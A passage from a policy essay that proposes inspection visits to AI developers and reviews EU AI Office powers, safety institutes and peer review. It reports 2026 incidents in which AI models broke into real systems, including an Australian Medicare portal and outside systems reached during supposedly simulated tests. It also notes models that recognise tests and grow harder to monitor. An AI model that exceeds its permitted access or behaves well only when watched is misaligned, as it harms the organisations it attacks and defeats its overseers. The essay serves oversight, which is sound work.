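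These rules do not let officials enter a building or interview staff. The amended AI Act separately lets the AI Office inspect a company's premises if the company develops both a model and the system built on it, such as a chatbot. The AI Office needs a judge's authorisation if national law requires one, and EU product-safety law allows the inspections to be unannounced. The power covers duties on systems, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine, but not the duty to control a model's most serious risks. It also applies only within the EU, and most of the leading laboratories are in the United States.

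So far the AI Office has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for the providers of the most powerful models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received requests, The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported. Most had not yet been in informal contact with the Office. OpenAI and Anthropic had been in talks with the Commission since July and had handed over documents voluntarily, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

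In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office had judged those documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. In November the Commission also asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). By 6 December it was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Four months after its powers began, the Commission was still using the mildest of them. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing models from both companies by 10 September, but Anthropic had offered it access to its Mythos model before the powers began.

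The slow start is partly due to the team's small size. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the Commission counted more than 40 staff working on AI safety, out of more than 140 in the whole Office. Christoph noted that Pour Demain, a non-governmental organisation, has recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

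Britain founded a testing institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023, and the United States soon set up its own, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither government initially gave its institute the legal power to demand access to a model. The institutes relied on agreements such as the ones OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American institute in August 2024, which cover major models before and after release. Follow-up can be very fast. In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI reported that it fixed them within one business day. But the institutes mostly study what models can do, and much less how companies handle mistakes. A company that dislikes a result can also decline to renew its agreement.

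In 2023 the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers through its Hiroshima process. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting scheme based on the code, in which companies describe how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents. Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The OECD publishes the answers but does not check them. A monitoring body could still save a year of drafting by starting from this questionnaire, which companies in several countries have already accepted.

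Developers sometimes invite outside organisations to test a model or criticise a safety argument. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, have both worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. The company decides what the reviewers see and for how long. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models for anyone to download in August 2025, outside experts commented on how it had estimated the risk of misuse. OpenAI came close to proper follow-up in this case by publishing which of their recommendations it had adopted and which it had rejected.

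The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, publishes the AI Safety Index, a comparison of AI developers. Its staff collect evidence, and a panel of outside experts grades each company from A to F. In the December 2025 edition, none of the eight companies scored above a C+. No other scheme compares rivals so openly. But the experts can grade only what companies disclose, so a careful company whose lawyers limit disclosure may get a lower grade than a careless one that publishes more. The Institute's campaigning also gives companies an easy reason to dismiss a bad grade.

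### A company visit, step by step

None of these schemes sends people to a developer to look around and talk to staff in private. Suppose a government passed a law allowing such visits, and a panel of experts used it to spend ten working days at a developer.

Unannounced entry works well for the CPT at police stations but would achieve little at an AI developer, because the evidence consists of logs, fault reports and chat messages, which staff can delete from home. A duty to preserve all records from the moment the panel announces its visit would be more useful. The AI Office can already impose such a duty on the makers of some AI systems. The company would get about a week's notice but would not know which teams and test runs the visitors would pick. It might move an awkward experiment to another data centre, as some police forces have moved detainees. The panel could check for this in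 the bills for computing time, as the CPT does in custody registers.

The visitors should choose people to interview from a complete staff list, including contractors and those who left in the past year. No manager or company lawyer should be in the room, and the law should override confidentiality agreements for these interviews. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it and warned them that they could lose their shares if they refused. The most useful witnesses are probably the engineers who run the test environments and the people on call at weekends.

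The visitors would ask for the company's list of incidents and compare it with engineers' fault reports, security alerts and a sample of raw logs. A list with no near misses in a year should worry them as much as a crowded prison that records no injuries. They would also ask for the results of every safety test the company ran on a model and compare them with those it published.

Eight people cannot evaluate a leading model in ten days, but they can watch the company rerun five or six of its own tests, change some of the questions and see whether the results hold. The EU's standard of staff-level access would suit this work and should extend to models that only employees use.

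The visitors would read sensitive files on the company's own machines, without copying code or weights. Before publication, the company would have 21 days to mark trade secrets and security weaknesses, which would go into a confidential annex for the regulator. This is the minimum period that the Commission allows for comments on its preliminary findings. The company could not remove a conclusion. A sentence such as "staff did not know which test machines could reach the internet" reveals no trade secrets to a competitor.

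An employee who tells the panel about an unreported incident risks their career in an industry with very few employers. The law should forbid reprisals, and someone outside the company should check a year later what has happened to the people interviewed. Interviewing many people also helps, because if the visitors talk to 60 people, most of whom have nothing to report, management cannot easily tell who mentioned the incident. Between visits, staff need a confidential channel. The AI Office opened one in August for people who work with AI providers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

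On the last day the visitors would present their findings to management and ask for immediate action on anything urgent, as the CPT does.

### Peer review and follow-up for companies

Developers could review one another. American nuclear operators have done so since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, through an institute that sends engineers from other plants to inspect each one. The institute keeps its reports confidential, but its ratings influence what operators pay for insurance. AI companies compete more directly and guard their methods more closely than nuclear operators do, and competition law limits what they can agree on. But OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results, so some exchange is possible.

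Peer review is more promising among the governments that supervise developers. Evaluators from one country's testing institute could assess another country's regulator, and a plenary could debate the result, as GRECO's does. Christoph noted that the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea already belong to an international network on testing advanced AI. The network's staff could make up for the shortage of delegates who can tell a good test from a bad one.

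GRECO's 18-month reporting deadline would not work for companies. Anthropic released three versions of its Opus model between May and November 2025, about three months apart. At that pace a developer would have released six more versions before it had to report on what the visitors found. Recommendations should therefore concern habits that outlast any one model, and the deadline should depend on the task:

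| What the panel asks for | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Close a dangerous gap, such as a test environment that can reach the internet | 7 days | The national regulator, by repeating the test |
| Change a procedure, such as how soon staff review the logs of test runs | 3 months | The regulator, from records |
| Create something new, such as a safety team that reports directly to the board | 6 months | The panel, at its next visit |

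A panel could do no more than publicize a company's inaction, so it should pass such cases to the regulator. In the EU, the Commission can accept a company's commitments and make them binding, which would turn a recommendation into an enforceable duty.

### What visits would have found in 2026

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model got into four Australian government systems, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It had found a way to make a server run its instructions without an account or password. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, when it reviewed earlier activity after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

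Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the model had opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). The prime minister complained about the delay, according to *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026).

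The delay was 84 days, and for about 58 of them OpenAI did not know what had happened. A delegation visiting in early July would have found no entry in the incident list and could have found the intrusion only by luck, in a sample of logs. But it could have asked who reviews the records of test runs and how soon. Based on the answer, it would have made a recommendation that might have shortened those 58 days more than any other measure.

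For the remaining 26 days, people inside the company knew about the incident, and a competent delegation visiting then would have heard about it quickly. But with two visits a year, each lasting 12 calendar days including a weekend, the chance that one would overlap with those 26 days is only about one in five. Even if one had, Australia would have learned of the incident about two weeks earlier on average.

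A duty to report would have worked better at this stage. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it. Under an equivalent rule, Australia would have known by about 20 August, but no such rule protected it. Australia has not signed the AI convention, and the United States has not ratified it. California's 2025 law also requires frontier developers to report critical incidents, but it counts a loss of control only if someone is injured or killed.

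The Australian government was also slow. Services Australia read the email on 11 September, told the national cybersecurity agency on 15 September and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traced delays and worries in Canberra through officials' emails and text messages. An agreed contact point in each government would have prevented most of that delay at almost no cost.

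A visit would have been more likely to catch the problem behind Anthropic's incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September the company disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A visitor can ask an engineer to try to reach an outside website from the test environment and see the result within a minute. This is the closest equivalent in AI monitoring to measuring a prison cell. But the setting can change again the next day, so the panel should recommend that the company run this check automatically before every test and keep the results.

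The Hugging Face attack was harder to prevent because visitors could not have known about a flaw that nobody had discovered. But they might have asked how quickly an alarm would sound if a model escaped.

There may be more incidents than companies have disclosed. According to Cornelißen, outside researchers reported on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of software packages, in May. In October the AI Office's scientific advisers also raised the concern that many incidents go unreported. The best available remedy is a list of incidents that inspectors can compare with logs, because a company cannot know in advance which logs they will read.

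### Twelve developers, two visits a year

A visiting programme for the whole industry would be smaller than it sounds. Twelve developers, each with two visits a year by eight people for ten working days, would need 1,920 person-days on site:

12 developers × 2 visits × 8 people × 10 days = 1,920

That is 24 visits and 240 days in the field, somewhat more than the CPT completed in 2025 with a secretariat of 28. If each person-day on site requires two more for preparation and writing, the total is 5,760 person-days, or about 26 people working full time for 220 days a year.

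A cheaper version would replace the second visit with a three-day visit by four people to check progress on earlier recommendations. This would cut time on site to 1,104 person-days and staff to about 15. It would probably be the better design even if money were plentiful, because a company can prepare more easily for a large delegation than for four people with a list of its old promises.

The programme needs engineers who understand how developers train and test models, but they are hard to recruit because they could earn several times as much working for a developer.

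### Objections from companies and governments

A report on the habits behind the 2026 incidents, such as leaving logs unread and trusting that a test environment was closed, would still be useful after three months, because such habits can survive several generations of models. Developers will argue that a report is out of date by the time it appears, and they are right about findings on a particular model. Incidents in progress need a reporting duty and a telephone number to call, whatever the panel does.

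Security is a more serious objection. A leading model's weights are worth stealing, and some governments will not want foreigners near a model that can find software flaws. The EU rules partly address this by requiring the Commission to check that an expert has proper security arrangements before appointing them. Eight visitors who may not copy anything also add little to the risk from thousands of employees and contractors. For models with dangerous abilities in cybersecurity or biology, the host government could insist on its own vetted experts, but the panel should then state in its report that it relied on them.

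Many of the best-qualified experts have worked for the companies they would inspect. According to the European Commission, the AI Office's Scientific Panel has 60 independent members, all of whom publish declarations of interest. At least two of them, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. Former employees know where the problems are likely to be, and some are outspoken critics, so excluding them all would be a mistake. The EU's rules for model evaluators take into account any contract with a developer in the previous 12 months. A visiting panel should apply at least that rule, bar anyone who still holds shares in a developer, and never send people to a company that once employed them.

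Models can also behave differently when someone is testing them. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. A model that behaves well only when tested will pass any evaluation it recognises. Uuk noted that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This problem affects visits less than laboratory tests, because visits also examine what models have already done in ordinary use. The Anthropic incidents show a further danger, because the company's models attacked real organisations while they believed, or had at least been told, that nothing around them was real.

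The hardest objection is that most major developers are based outside the countries that are party to the convention. A plausible list of twelve would include seven American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceXAI), four Chinese ones (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai) and France's Mistral, the only one with its headquarters in a party's territory. China has not signed the convention. The EU can demand documents and model access from anyone who sells there, but interviews and log checks at headquarters need the consent of the American or Chinese government, or of the company. A realistic programme would begin with Mistral and the European offices of American firms, and invite the others to volunteer. Some might accept, because refusing would embarrass a company that says it wants regulation.

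### The agreement with Microsoft

In 2026 the Council of Europe and Microsoft signed a framework agreement to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the age of AI (Council of Europe, 2026).

Microsoft helped to pay for the Council of Europe's work against cybercrime in the 2000s, and in 2017 the Council agreed to work with several technology firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. These arrangements did little harm to its monitoring, because none of its bodies examined technology companies. They would pose a greater risk to the monitoring of AI, because Microsoft develops models, holds a large stake in OpenAI and sells software to many of the governments that a panel would review. The Council's staff would serve that panel and draft its reports while their colleagues managed the partnership with the companies.

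Nothing suggests that Microsoft has asked for favourable treatment, and the Council needs people who understand the technology. But a government or a rival that received a harsh report could cite the agreement as evidence of bias, and the panel would have no good answer unless it had set rules beforehand. The Council should publish the full text of the agreement and disclose any money, software or staff that Microsoft provides. Staff who manage the partnership should not work for the panel. If developers pay for visits, they should do so only through a compulsory fee on all developers, as many countries charge banks for their supervision. If the panel ever visits Microsoft, its report should mention the agreement on the first page.
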